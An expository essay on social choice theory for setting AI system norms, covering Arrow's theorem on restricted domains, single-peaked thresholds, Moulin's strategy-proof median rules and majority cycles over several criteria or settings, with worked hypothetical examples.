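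These figures are a poor guide to any particular role, because they come from a model in which people are equally likely to hold every ranking. A role that affects the rankings could raise or lower the risk of a cycle. Suppose it leaves people with only the forum's three rankings, each equally likely. This halves the number of possible rankings but raises the chance of a cycle among three people from 5.6% to 22%. Among 101 people, the chance exceeds 99%, because a majority is very unlikely to share one ranking.

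### Why Arrow's theorem holds on many restricted domains

Even on a narrower domain, a forum that cannot rely on majority voting often has no alternative rule that meets Arrow's other conditions. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark 2002) surveys the results, most of which build on a 1979 theorem by Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite.

The theorem starts from free triples, which are sets of three options that people may rank in any way, whatever restrictions apply elsewhere on the list. By independence, the group's ranking of those three options depends only on how people rank them. So Arrow's theorem applies to the three as if they were the whole list, and one person must dictate the group's ranking of them.

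That person's power extends to any free triple that shares two options with the first. Suppose the forum's fourth option, "reduce", is available again, and both "remove, label, leave" and "label, leave, reduce" are free triples. Each triple has a dictator. Both dictators settle the choice between "label" and "leave", so they must be the same person. Sharing only one option would not be enough, because two different dictators might then never have to decide the same pair.

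Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite called a domain saturating if it has at least two pairs of options that people may rank differently, and any two such pairs are linked by a chain of free triples, each sharing two options with the next. They proved that when everyone has the same set of permitted rankings and the domain is saturating, any rule that satisfies Pareto and independence has a dictator. Pairs that everyone must rank the same way do not prevent this, because Pareto makes the group rank them as everyone does, including the dictator.

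If the members of the group that agrees about 97 of its 100 norms may rank the top three in any way, those three are a free triple. Every other pair is settled, so the domain is saturating. No voting rule, including majority voting, can then meet Arrow's conditions, even though the role has settled all but three of the 4,950 pairwise comparisons. Le Breton and Weymark give a four-option version of this example, in which everyone ranks one option last.

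A free triple requires more than the possibility of a cycle. If the forum's three rankings are the only possible ones, majority voting can cycle, but the rule from the previous section that keeps a default order unless everyone objects still meets Arrow's conditions. Even a free triple need not produce an overall dictator when people's permitted rankings differ. Le Breton and Weymark describe two people who may rank three options freely, but one always puts a fourth option first and the other always puts it last. A rule can avoid an overall dictator in this case only in a technical sense, because one person decides every comparison among the three free options and the other gets their way on the fourth.

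Much of the survey concerns restrictions that economists regard as natural, such as the assumption that everyone prefers more of each good. These settle many comparisons in advance, but they leave free triples wherever goods have to be traded off. Suppose an AI system that transcribes meetings has three possible settings:

| Setting | Speed score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 6 |
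| Balanced | 2 | 3 |
| Fast | 6 | 1 |

All three users want more speed and more accuracy. One cares mainly about accuracy and ranks the careful setting first, then balanced, then fast. Another judges a setting by its weaker score, with speed as a tie-breaker, and ranks balanced, fast, careful. The third adds the two scores, giving speed slightly more weight, and ranks fast, careful, balanced. Majorities prefer careful to balanced, balanced to fast, and fast to careful, so majority preferences form a cycle even though the task is narrow and the users agree on what counts as better.

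The domain of standard economic preferences over two or more divisible public goods is saturating. So is the domain in which each person has an ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions and prefers options closer to it. But if that space is a line, preferences are single-peaked and there are no free triples, because nobody can rank the middle of three options last. The number of goods also matters when each person trades off goods at a constant personal rate. With two goods, a rule that follows the person with the median rate satisfies Arrow's conditions, but with three or more, the domain is saturating.

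Le Breton and Weymark conclude that economic restrictions offer no satisfactory way around Arrow's theorem for rules that rank all the options, except when the options are one-dimensional and preferences are single-peaked. Their results are more mixed for rules that only choose from a feasible set. Their economic examples involve infinitely many options, and the chains that link one triple of options to another often pass through options that a short list of norms would not contain. A role with a few norms might therefore break the chain. But this wouldn't help much if people could still rank some three norms in any order, because one person would still dictate the ranking of those three.

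### The objection that only the actual stakeholders matter

The argument so far concerns preferences people could have. A critic might reply that a forum's members have only one actual set of preferences, so it doesn't matter what a rule would do if they had others. The economist Paul Samuelson defended his approach to social welfare against Arrow in this way. He wrote that only one of the 2,197 possible patterns of rankings is needed: "It could be any one, but it is only one."

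The objection does not apply to the forum's cycle, which occurs in a single profile. It also assumes that the designer knows the profile, but a designer who hopes to infer a pattern from the role alone does not. Even a designer who has surveyed the stakeholders may want to know whether a few survey errors would change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this kind of sensitivity analysis as another reason to consider more than one profile.

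Sen replied to Samuelson that if the one profile "could be any one", the domain is still unrestricted. Samuelson's actual objection was to any requirement that the rankings a rule produces for different profiles be consistent with one another, such as independence. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, agree and call the dispute over the number of profiles a red herring, but they accept Samuelson's conclusion that Arrow's theorem left welfare economics intact.

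Other economists answered Samuelson on his own ground. Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, published versions of Arrow's theorem for a single fixed profile in 1976, and Robert Pollak gave a clearer one in 1979. As Fleurbaey and Mongin state it, the theorem keeps Pareto and a complete, transitive group ranking, and adds two assumptions:

- Diversity: for every possible pattern of preferences over three imaginary options, the profile contains three real options that people rank in that pattern.
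- Neutrality: if each person's preference between x and y matches their preference between z and w, the group must rank x against y in the same way as z against w.

So one person's strict preferences match the group's on every pair. Neutrality replaces independence, which imposes no constraint when there is only one profile.

Feldman and Serrano (2008) report in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that Parks's version of the diversity assumption needs at least 3^n options for n people, which is 27 for three people and 59,049 for ten. A role with five candidate norms has far too few options to satisfy it, so narrowing the role does make a difference here.

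Feldman and Serrano, however, prove versions that need far fewer options. One of their examples fits the forum if the forum considers a fourth policy, a public poll on whether the post is true. The remove-first member dislikes the publicity, the leave-first member thinks a poll is even worse than a label, and the label-first member thinks a poll is worse than leaving the post alone but better than removing it.

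| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Remove-first | remove, label, leave, poll |
| Leave-first | leave, remove, label, poll |
| Label-first | label, leave, poll, remove |

For more than two people, Feldman and Serrano strengthen neutrality so that extra support cannot hurt an option. With strict rankings, this means that if the group ranks x above y, and everyone who prefers x to y also prefers w to z, then the group ranks w above z. Anyone who prevails alone on one pair therefore prevails on every pair. The argument then runs as follows:

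1. All three members prefer "label" to "poll", so by Pareto the group does too.
2. If the group ranks "label" above "remove", the label-first member has prevailed alone, and so prevails on every pair.
3. Otherwise "remove" is at least level with "label", and therefore above "poll". Only the remove-first and leave-first members prefer "remove" to "poll", so these two prevail whenever they agree. They agree that "remove" is better than "label", so the group ranks it higher.
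4. If the group also ranks "remove" above "leave", the remove-first member has prevailed alone. If not, "leave" is at least level with "remove" and so above "label", and the leave-first member has prevailed alone.

In every case, the group's ranking is one member's ranking. This result requires only three people and four norms, and no hypothetical profiles. Feldman and Serrano seem to be mistaken when they add that the fourth option could be dropped. Without "poll", the three members do not all agree on any pair, and a group ranking that ties all three options satisfies the remaining conditions without a dictator.

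Samuelson objected to neutrality, calling it "gratuitous". He imagined two people dividing 100 chocolates. If one person has all 100, many observers would say that giving one to the other person is an improvement. But handing over all 100 produces the same pattern of preferences, since one person loses and the other gains, so neutrality requires the group to count that as an improvement too. Feldman and Serrano reply that neutrality is hard to dismiss because majority voting is neutral, as is any procedure that only counts who prefers what.

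Whether a forum should accept neutrality depends on whether its voting rule may treat norms differently because of their content. The single-profile theorems apply to a forum that wants its rule to treat all norms alike. But a forum might reasonably require broader support for removing posts than for labelling them, because removal does more to silence people. The theorems do not apply to such a rule because it is not neutral.

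The word "dictator" also means less when there is only one profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Aanund Hylland's remark that such a person may simply have been on the winning side every time. In a single-crossing profile with an odd number of people, the person in the middle fits this description under majority voting, and nobody has reason to complain. The forum's members do, because a group ranking that follows any one of the three puts some option above another that the other two prefer.

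## Roles with one adjustable setting

The claim that a narrow role prevents majority cycles is strongest when the role leaves only one quantity to decide. A spam filter needs a level of strictness, a self-driving car needs a following distance, and a system that hands difficult cases to a person needs a confidence threshold for doing so. Stakeholders may want very different settings, but the settings lie on the same numerical axis for everyone.

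### Why each person has one best level

Suppose a filter removes posts whose estimated probability of being spam is above a threshold. It can remove a legitimate post or miss spam, and people differ in how bad they think missed spam is relative to a wrong removal. Call this ratio c. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) shows that a person's expected loss is lowest when the threshold is 1/(1+c). Someone who thinks missed spam is four times as bad as a wrong removal (c = 4) would want a threshold of 20%. Someone who thinks a wrong removal is four times as bad as missed spam (c = 1/4) would want 80%, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works out for classifiers in general.

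The counts in the table below come from a hypothetical cancer example in *Fairness On The Ground*, with patients relabelled as posts. Nine of the 34 posts are spam. The posts fall into four risk groups, in which about 50%, 25%, 17% and 10% are spam. Level 1 removes nothing, and each higher level removes one more group, starting with the riskiest. The last five columns show the loss to five stakeholders, calculated as the number of wrong removals plus c times the number of missed spam posts.

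| Level | Wrong removals | Missed spam | A (c = 0.5) | B (c = 1.5) | C (c = 2.5) | D (c = 8) | E (c = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | **4.5** | 13.5 | 22.5 | 72 | 108 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | **11** | **15** | 37 | 53 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 27 | 35 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 18.5 | **24** | 28 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | **25** |

The five rankings are single-peaked because each step up the scale removes more legitimate posts per piece of spam than the one before. The ratios for the four steps are 1, 3, 5 and 9, and a person wants to take a step only if c is larger than its ratio. Someone who doesn't want to take one step therefore won't want to take any later step, so each person has one best setting, which may be the lowest, and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

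This argument holds only if the filter's scores put the groups in the right order. If the filter mistakenly scored the 25% group above the 50% group, someone with c = 2 would face costs of 18, 20 and 15 at levels 1, 2 and 3. That person would rank level 2 below both its neighbours, so their preferences would not be single-peaked.

Even then, majorities could not cycle if the stakeholders differed only in c, because their preferences would be single-crossing when they are ordered by c. A person favours moving from any level to a stricter one exactly when c exceeds the ratio of extra wrong removals to extra spam caught.

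Handing cases to a person works similarly. Suppose the person would always get the case right, and a mistake by the system is ten times as bad as an interruption. The system should hand over whenever its confidence is below 90%. If a mistake is only four times as bad, the cut-off is 75%. Under the rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the system defers when the person is more likely to be right than the model. This rule allows for human error but gives no weight to interruptions. Such rules depend on accurate probabilities, as *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) points out for agents that query clinical databases.

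A longer following distance makes a car less likely to collide but lengthens the trip. If each extra metre adds less safety than the last and at least as much travel time, each person again has one best distance.

### Choosing a level for five stakeholders

The five stakeholders' ideal levels are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. Level 2, the median, wins every pairwise vote, as Black's result predicts. It beats level 1 by four votes to one, and each of the other levels by three to two.

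Suppose the forum asks each person for an ideal level and adopts the median. Nobody can gain by exaggerating:

- D and E want a stricter filter. But their reports are already above the median, so raising them changes nothing, and lowering them cannot make the filter stricter.
- A wants a more lenient filter, but A's report is already below the median. A can change the result only by reporting a level above 2, which makes the filter stricter.
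- B and C already have the level they want.

Averaging the reports would reward exaggeration. Honest reports average 2.8, but D could raise this to 3 by reporting 5, and B could lower it to 2.6 by reporting 1. If everybody exaggerates as far as the scale allows, A, B and C report 1, D and E report 5, and the average is 2.6. If the form accepted any number and the others reported honestly, E could get a level of 5 by reporting 16.

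### Moulin's strategy-proof rules

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when people may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. When preferences are single-peaked, many more rules are strategy-proof, and the economist Hervé Moulin described them in 1980.

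As Elkind and colleagues state the theorem, it concerns n people whose preferences are single-peaked on a fixed axis. A rule is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and never picks a level when everyone prefers another if and only if it works as follows. It takes the n reported ideals, adds n−1 fixed values, and selects the median of the whole list. These fixed values are known as phantom votes, and the designer sets them before anyone reports. With five stakeholders there are four:

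| Phantom votes | Level chosen | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | Takes the second-strictest ideal |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Takes the strictest ideal |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Keeps level 3 unless everyone wants to move the same way |
| 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 | 2.6 | Roughly follows the average |

The rule that keeps level 3 is an example of what *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) calls a target rule. If everyone wants to move in the same direction from the target, the rule picks the ideal level closest to it. The last rule spreads the phantom votes evenly along the scale and requires a filter that allows fractional levels. Here it gives 2.6, the same level that averaging produced once everyone exaggerated.

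Moulin's theorem also covers groups with an even number of people, because n ideals and n−1 phantom votes always add up to an odd number. A panel of six therefore needs no separate tie-breaking rule. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of phantom votes to another. That choice is a value judgement, and it determines how many people must want a stricter filter before the forum adopts one.

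### When the middle option comes last

The forum's options for borderline posts also have a natural order of severity, but the leave-first group ranks the middle option, labeling, last. Its members prefer removal to a label because a public verdict may be more humiliating than a deletion.

Research on labels makes this reaction believable. In *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms*, Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020) interviewed 15 Americans and collected diaries from another 23, all of whom read low-credibility news sites. Many saw labels as paternalistic, biased and punitive. *WARNING This Contains Misinformation* (2024) describes earlier research in which some users felt patronised by labels, while others found them insufficient or wanted platforms to remove the posts. This is evidence that people dislike labels for different reasons, but not that anyone holds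 the leave-first group's full ranking.

If the leave-first group instead ranked "leave" first, then "label", then "remove", "label" would beat both other options and the cycle would disappear. If each group has 30 members, only 16 of the leave-first members need to change their ranking, because "label" then beats "remove" by 46 votes to 44. The forum might persuade them by redesigning the label so that it adds context about the claim without seeming to judge the author.

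The shared sense of severity in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* held for individual articles. Whenever a majority of raters wanted a platform to reduce an article's distribution, a majority also wanted a label. Raters disagreed largely about how far the platform should go, and on 146 of the 368 articles, between 30% and 70% of them wanted a label. The paper proposes asking raters for a single score of how much action a post deserves, with rising cut-offs for labelling, reducing and removing. This would give the role a single setting, but partly because people could not express the leave-first group's ranking.

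A numerical setting can have the same problem if intermediate levels are useless to someone. A parent might let a child browse alone only with the strictest filter. A medium filter would still require supervision and would hide some useful posts, so the parent might rank level 5 first, level 1 second and level 3 last.

### Different scales and several effects

People can also agree that options differ in severity but disagree about their order. Suppose the forum is choosing between leaving posts up, labelling them and reducing their distribution, and it again has three equal groups:

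- One group opposes intervention and thinks reduced distribution is the most severe step. It ranks leave, label, reduce.
- Another wants a mild intervention and thinks a label is the milder kind. It ranks label, reduce, leave.
- The last also wants a mild intervention, but thinks reduced distribution is milder because it does not embarrass the author. It ranks reduce, leave, label.

Each group's ranking is single-peaked on its own scale of severity, but "leave" still beats "label", "label" beats "reduce", and "reduce" beats "leave". This cycle arises because two groups want the mildest intervention but disagree about which one is mildest.

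Some evidence suggests that this disagreement is limited. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* varied whether raters saw reduced distribution or labels first. Raters chose reduced distribution in 29% of ratings when it came first and 25% when it came second, but labels were more popular either way. Because these are totals, a minority of raters could still have a different scale.

A single setting can also have several effects. If everyone agrees on the size of each effect and differs only in how to weigh them, three effects can cause a cycle, but two opposing effects, like the filter's, cannot. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot that decides whether to carry out an instruction, ask a person about it or refuse, based on penalties set by its operator. Asking helps when an instruction is ambiguous, but the paper also assigns a penalty to asking about unsafe instructions, because a person who insists may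 get the robot to carry them out.

Suppose the operator must choose how readily such a robot asks, and the three settings have these illustrative costs:

| Setting | Interruptions | Mistakes on ambiguous instructions | Unsafe actions after someone insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rarely | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask sometimes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ask often | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Three stakeholders accept all these numbers, but each has reason to ignore one column:

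- A bystander whom the robot never interrupts counts only mistakes and unsafe actions. The totals are 8, 5 and 6, so the bystander ranks sometimes, often, rarely.
- A user whose colleagues would never insist on anything unsafe counts interruptions and mistakes. The totals are 8, 9 and 6, which gives often, rarely, sometimes.
- A user who always gives precise instructions counts interruptions and unsafe actions. The totals are 0, 6 and 12, which gives rarely, sometimes, often.

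Majorities prefer "rarely" to "sometimes", "sometimes" to "often", and "often" to "rarely". A designer therefore cannot rule out cycles just because a role has one adjustable setting. The designer also needs to know how many separate things the setting changes.

### What a median does not settle

Even when preferences are single-peaked, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the filter example, the five stakeholders' losses add up to 123 at level 2, the median, and 104 at level 3. Level 2 is much worse for D and E and only slightly better for B and C. This comparison assumes that all five mind a wrong removal equally.

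The forum could take strength of preference into account by averaging everyone's c. The average is 4.9, which makes level 3 the best choice. But D could then claim a c of 10 instead of 8, which would raise the average to 5.3 and the filter to level 4, D's ideal. Moulin's rules avoid this manipulation by using only people's ideal levels, so they can't account for strength of preference, whatever phantom votes are chosen.

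AI training involves a similar trade-off. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that under existing RLHF methods, one strategic rater can leave a model substantially misaligned. It also shows that with k raters, any strategy-proof method must perform k times worse than the best policy. The paper's proposed method uses a median and is only approximately strategy-proof, but under certain assumptions about the data, it approaches the best policy as the number of raters and samples grows.

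Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, count which of two answers each person prefers but not how strongly, so that no one can exaggerate the strength of their preference. They also derive methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, but these methods require information about preference strength, which the simple votes don't record.

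A median can also fail to protect a minority when most raters overlook harm to its members. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who are mostly insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images. A system trained on the majority's judgements of harmfulness will almost certainly cause harm. A filter's median level may be too lenient for the people affected, and its scores may also be wrong, because it has learned to rate such posts as harmless. Phantom votes at the strict end can change the level but cannot correct the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from among those most affected or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

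Requiring a larger majority does not always protect a minority. As *Remove, Reduce, Inform* explains, a two-thirds requirement helps a group whose posts platforms remove too often. But a group that faces violence because of false rumours may need platforms to act with less than majority support.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats minority protection as one of three separate reasons for withholding society's consent from an option. The paper adapts another of Moulin's ideas, the proportional veto core, which lets a group block a share of the options roughly proportional to its share of the population.

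### Settings that users can choose for themselves

Stakeholders do not need a common level if each can have their own, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for systems that hardly affect outsiders. People then lose only what they would have gained by cooperating. A filter that hides posts from one reader is such a system. But a filter that deletes posts for everybody affects other readers, a car's following distance affects other drivers, and a handover threshold affects the staff who receive the cases.

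Personal settings may not end the conflict, because some people care what others see. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls such preferences "nosy" and gives the example of not wanting anyone to see bomb-building instructions. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a study in which only 52.4% of participants preferred a personal setting for hate speech to a platform-wide default. The users interviewed for the paper recognised that managing their own settings takes effort. The controls may also not work well. One participant in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) found that asking TikTok to show less of something tended to bring more of it.

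*Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that developers sort rules into three classes before they aggregate any preferences:

| Class | Kind of rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Public prohibitions | Aggregate people's preferences |
| II | Matters of reasonable disagreement | Set a default that users can change |
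| III | Protections for rights or vulnerable users | Impose a fixed constraint, with a way to appeal |

The paper argues that aggregation can help where public opinion converges. This seems too restrictive for roles with one setting. The five stakeholders' ideals span the whole scale, yet majority voting still produces a clear winner, because it requires an orderly pattern of disagreement, not convergence. Aggregation also helps in Class II, since someone has to choose the default for users who never change it, and the median is a reasonable candidate.

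People can disagree about how to sort the rules, and the paper recommends that designers state who has the authority to decide. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for safety constraints, and says researchers should also report whether a constraint suppresses some populations more than others. Letting stakeholders vote on the classes might not settle the disagreement. Someone might want a hate-speech rule to be configurable, accept a fixed protection as second best, and like a majority decision least. With three classes to choose from, such rankings can combine with others to form a new majority cycle.

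## Roles judged by several criteria

In many roles, people compare whole designs that each do well on some criteria and badly on others. Suppose a hospital is choosing a norm for an AI system that summarises patients' records. Norm A calls for full summaries, norm B for an outline, and norm C for one-line headlines. Everyone accepts the same scores out of 10 for completeness and brevity. A gets 10 for completeness and 0 for brevity, and C gets 0 for completeness and 10 for brevity. People differ only in how much weight they give each criterion.

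### Two criteria with agreed scores

Suppose a person puts weight w on completeness and 1 − w on brevity, where w is between 0 and 1. A norm that scores x on completeness and y on brevity is worth wx + (1 − w)y to that person. A is worth 10w and C is worth 10 − 10w. If B scores (7, 6), it is worth 6 + w, so A is worth 9w − 6 more than B, which is positive when w is above 2/3.

Any norm's lead over another is also a linear function of w, so it changes sign at most once. When stakeholders are ordered by w, their preference between any two norms therefore switches at most once, which makes the profile single-crossing for any number of norms. The table shows the rankings for a good outline, with scores of (7, 6), and a poor one, with scores of (3, 4).

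| Weight on completeness | Ranking if B scores (7, 6) | Ranking if B scores (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4/11 | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| 4/11 to 1/2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Above 2/3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The profile with the good outline is single-peaked, with B in the middle, because nobody ranks that outline worst. The profile with the poor outline is value-restricted because nobody ranks that outline best. But if the stakeholders' weights cover all four ranges, this second profile isn't single-peaked on any axis, because each norm is worst for somebody.

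The scores alone determine which pattern appears. An imaginary norm with scores of (5, 5) would always be worth the average of A and C. The good outline scores higher than that on both criteria, so it is never the worst of the three, while the poor outline scores lower on both and is never the best.

Majority voting works in either case, for a reason that Elkind and colleagues credit to the economist Paul Rothstein. If an odd number of people are lined up by w and the middle person prefers one norm to another, everyone on at least one side of that person agrees, because preference between the two norms switches at most once along the line. Together with the middle person, they form a majority. If five stakeholders have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, the majority ranking matches that of the person at 0.45, which is B, C, A with the good outline and C, A, B with the poor one.

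*Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) studied a more general version of this idea, which Demange explains in *Majority relation and median representative ordering* (2011). Preferences are intermediate if, whenever two people agree about a pair of options, anyone whose characteristics lie between theirs agrees too. Weights on two criteria have this property, because a linear function of the weight w that is positive at two values is positive everywhere between them. *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences* (Gans and Smart, 1996) found that several conditions in earlier work on one-dimensional choices imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it, including one on the rate at which people would trade one good for another.

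A designer can therefore rule out majority cycles without asking anyone for their weights, but only if people combine the scores in the same way. The earlier meeting transcriber also had two agreed scores, but its users' preferences formed a cycle because one user judged each setting by its weaker score and put the balanced setting first. No weighted sum would put it first, because its scores, like the poor outline's, were too low.

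### A third criterion

Now suppose the hospital also cares about caution, meaning how reliably a summary flags doubtful entries. It scores three revised norms from 1 to 3:

| Norm | Completeness | Brevity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A physician puts a weight of 0.8 on completeness, a nurse puts 0.8 on brevity, and a safety officer puts 0.8 on caution. Each puts 0.1 on the other two criteria. For the physician, A is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.7. The other totals follow in the same way:

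| Stakeholder | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | A, B, C |
| Nurse | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | B, C, A |
| Safety officer | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | C, A, B |

The physician and the safety officer prefer A to B, the physician and the nurse prefer B to C, and the nurse and the safety officer prefer C to A. These preferences form a majority cycle, even though all three accept every score and add them up the same way.

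The cycle arises even when each person weights the criteria almost equally. If each person puts weight p on a favourite criterion and splits the rest equally between the other two, each norm in that person's ranking scores (3p − 1)/2 higher than the next. This gap is positive whenever p exceeds one third, so weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 produce the same cycle as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Other weights can produce the remaining three rankings. Someone who cares equally about completeness and brevity and ignores caution ranks B, A, C. Equal weights on the other two pairs of criteria give C, B, A and A, C, B. If stakeholders may have any weights, all six rankings are possible, and Arrow's theorem applies in full to the three norms.

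With two criteria, one number describes each stakeholder's weights, so the stakeholders fall along a line. With three, it takes two numbers, and there may be no natural middle stakeholder. Grandmont's result still applies if some set of weights is a median in every direction, with half the stakeholders on each side of any line through it. Demange points out that such a median typically does not exist.

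A profile with a third criterion is still single-crossing if people agree on how much that criterion matters. If everyone puts half their weight on caution, for example, only the split between completeness and brevity varies. A role might also set a pass mark on one criterion. If the hospital rejects any norm that scores below 2 on caution, only A and C remain, and C wins by two votes to one. If it sets that pass mark on brevity instead, A drops out and B beats C, so the outcome can depend on which criterion has the pass mark.

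People can also differ in several traits without causing majority cycles if each comparison depends on only one trait. Demange proves that majority preferences are transitive when people differ in several yes-or-no traits and their preferences are intermediate. If every combination of traits is possible, having intermediate preferences means that, for any two norms, a single trait determines which one a person prefers. Forum members who first decide whether to intervene, and then choose between labels and removal, fit this pattern if one trait determines each decision. Weighted criteria usually don't fit it, because a person's choice between two norms depends on all the weights.

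### Disputed scores

If people also disagree about the scores, two criteria are enough to produce a cycle. In the earlier example of norms scored for completeness and brevity, suppose the nurse and the safety officer both give completeness a weight of 0.45, while the physician gives it 0.8. The physician and the nurse think the outline scores (7, 6), but the safety officer thinks it scores (3, 4). The physician then ranks the norms A, B, C, the nurse ranks them B, C, A, and the safety officer ranks them C, A, B. These rankings produce the same cycle as before.

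The cycle requires disagreement about both the outline's scores and the weights. If all three accepted the same pair of scores for the outline, whichever pair it was, their preferences would be single-crossing. If they disagreed only about the outline's scores and not the weights, they would all agree on how A compares with C, so the three norms could not form a cycle.

This is one way a narrow role could help. The hospital can try the outline on a sample of records and count how many important findings it leaves out. If people then agree on the scores, the cycle disappears, even though they still want different things. Testing is less likely to produce agreement on scores for respectfulness or fairness, because people may read the same summaries and still disagree about what deserves a high score.

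### Two settings at once

A role can also have several adjustable settings. Suppose the hospital must decide how many findings and warnings a summary may contain, up to 20 of each. The nurse's ideal is 4 findings and 8 warnings, the physician's is 16 and 8, and the safety officer's is 10 and 20. Each person prefers combinations closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of the two settings. If the hospital fixes one setting, everyone's preferences over the other are single-peaked.

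The table shows each person's distance from their ideal through a series of votes that starts at 10 findings and 13 warnings. Lower numbers are better.

| Findings, warnings | Nurse | Physician | Safety officer | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 13 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | |
| 6, 15 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 6.4 | Nurse and safety officer |
| 16, 20 | 17.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | Physician and safety officer |
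| 16, 0 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 20.9 | Nurse and physician |

After three votes, the hospital's summaries have no warnings, and everyone would rather return to the starting point. This can happen even when preferences are single-peaked on each setting separately, because a proposal can change both settings and each majority can accept a loss on one for a gain on the other.

In 1967, Charles Plott worked out when a combination of settings can survive every such vote. If it is the ideal of exactly one person, the others must pair off so that the two people in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. For three people with different ideals, this requires all three ideals to lie on one straight line. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the result to a continuous population, where as many people must want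 to move the settings in any given range of directions as in the opposite range. Real stakeholders are unlikely to balance so exactly, and one person's change of mind could upset the balance.

Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that when people have smooth, well-behaved preferences over several dimensions, even modest differences in taste violate the known conditions for avoiding cycles. He judged these conditions to be probably about as restrictive as unanimity.

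When no combination can survive every vote, a sequence of majority votes can lead to almost any combination. Richard McKelvey proved this in 1976 for preferences that depend on distance, and Norman Schofield proved a version for differentiable preferences in 1978. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey showed that virtually all points generally belong to a single majority cycle, assuming only that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore usually reach almost any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point.

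Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, reported that some scholars thought such results ruled out a science of politics, while others were less worried. The theorem describes where votes could lead, which may be far from where they usually lead. Majorities tend to pull outcomes towards the centre, so an unrigged series of votes will probably end up there.

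A short list of norms would limit which outcomes a series of votes could reach, but it would not prevent cycles. On a graph with two settings, any three norms that do not lie on one straight line can be ranked in all six possible orders, provided people's ideals can be anywhere. Elkind and colleagues note that with m options, m − 1 dimensions are enough to produce any preference profile.

De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010) showed in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* that with two policy dimensions, there is generally no Condorcet winner even if people differ in only one trait. The hospital's three ideals could arise from experience alone. The least experienced staff might want 4 findings and 8 warnings, the most experienced 16 findings and 8 warnings, and those in between 10 findings and 20 warnings. The number of warnings they want rises and then falls as experience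 increases, so preferences between some combinations switch twice.

One remedy is to require a larger majority. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite outcome. Three equal camps with the hospital's ideals do not meet those conditions, because every combination loses to some other combination that wins 67% of the vote. Where the conditions hold, a 64% rule can still leave several norms unbeatable, and the hospital would then keep whichever it already had.

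### Deciding each setting separately

The hospital could instead forbid proposals that change both settings. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered voting on one dimension at a time as a response to McKelvey's theorem. Economists call the result a Kramer–Shepsle equilibrium, which *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* defines as a combination in which each setting is the majority's choice given the others.

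In the hospital, the median ideal is 10 for findings and 8 for warnings. No majority wants to change either number alone, so (10, 8) is stable under this rule. But the nurse and the safety officer both prefer 8 findings and 10 warnings, and would vote for that combination if both changes could be proposed together. The stability comes from the ban on joint proposals, since the stakeholders' preferences still form cycles over the full set of combinations.

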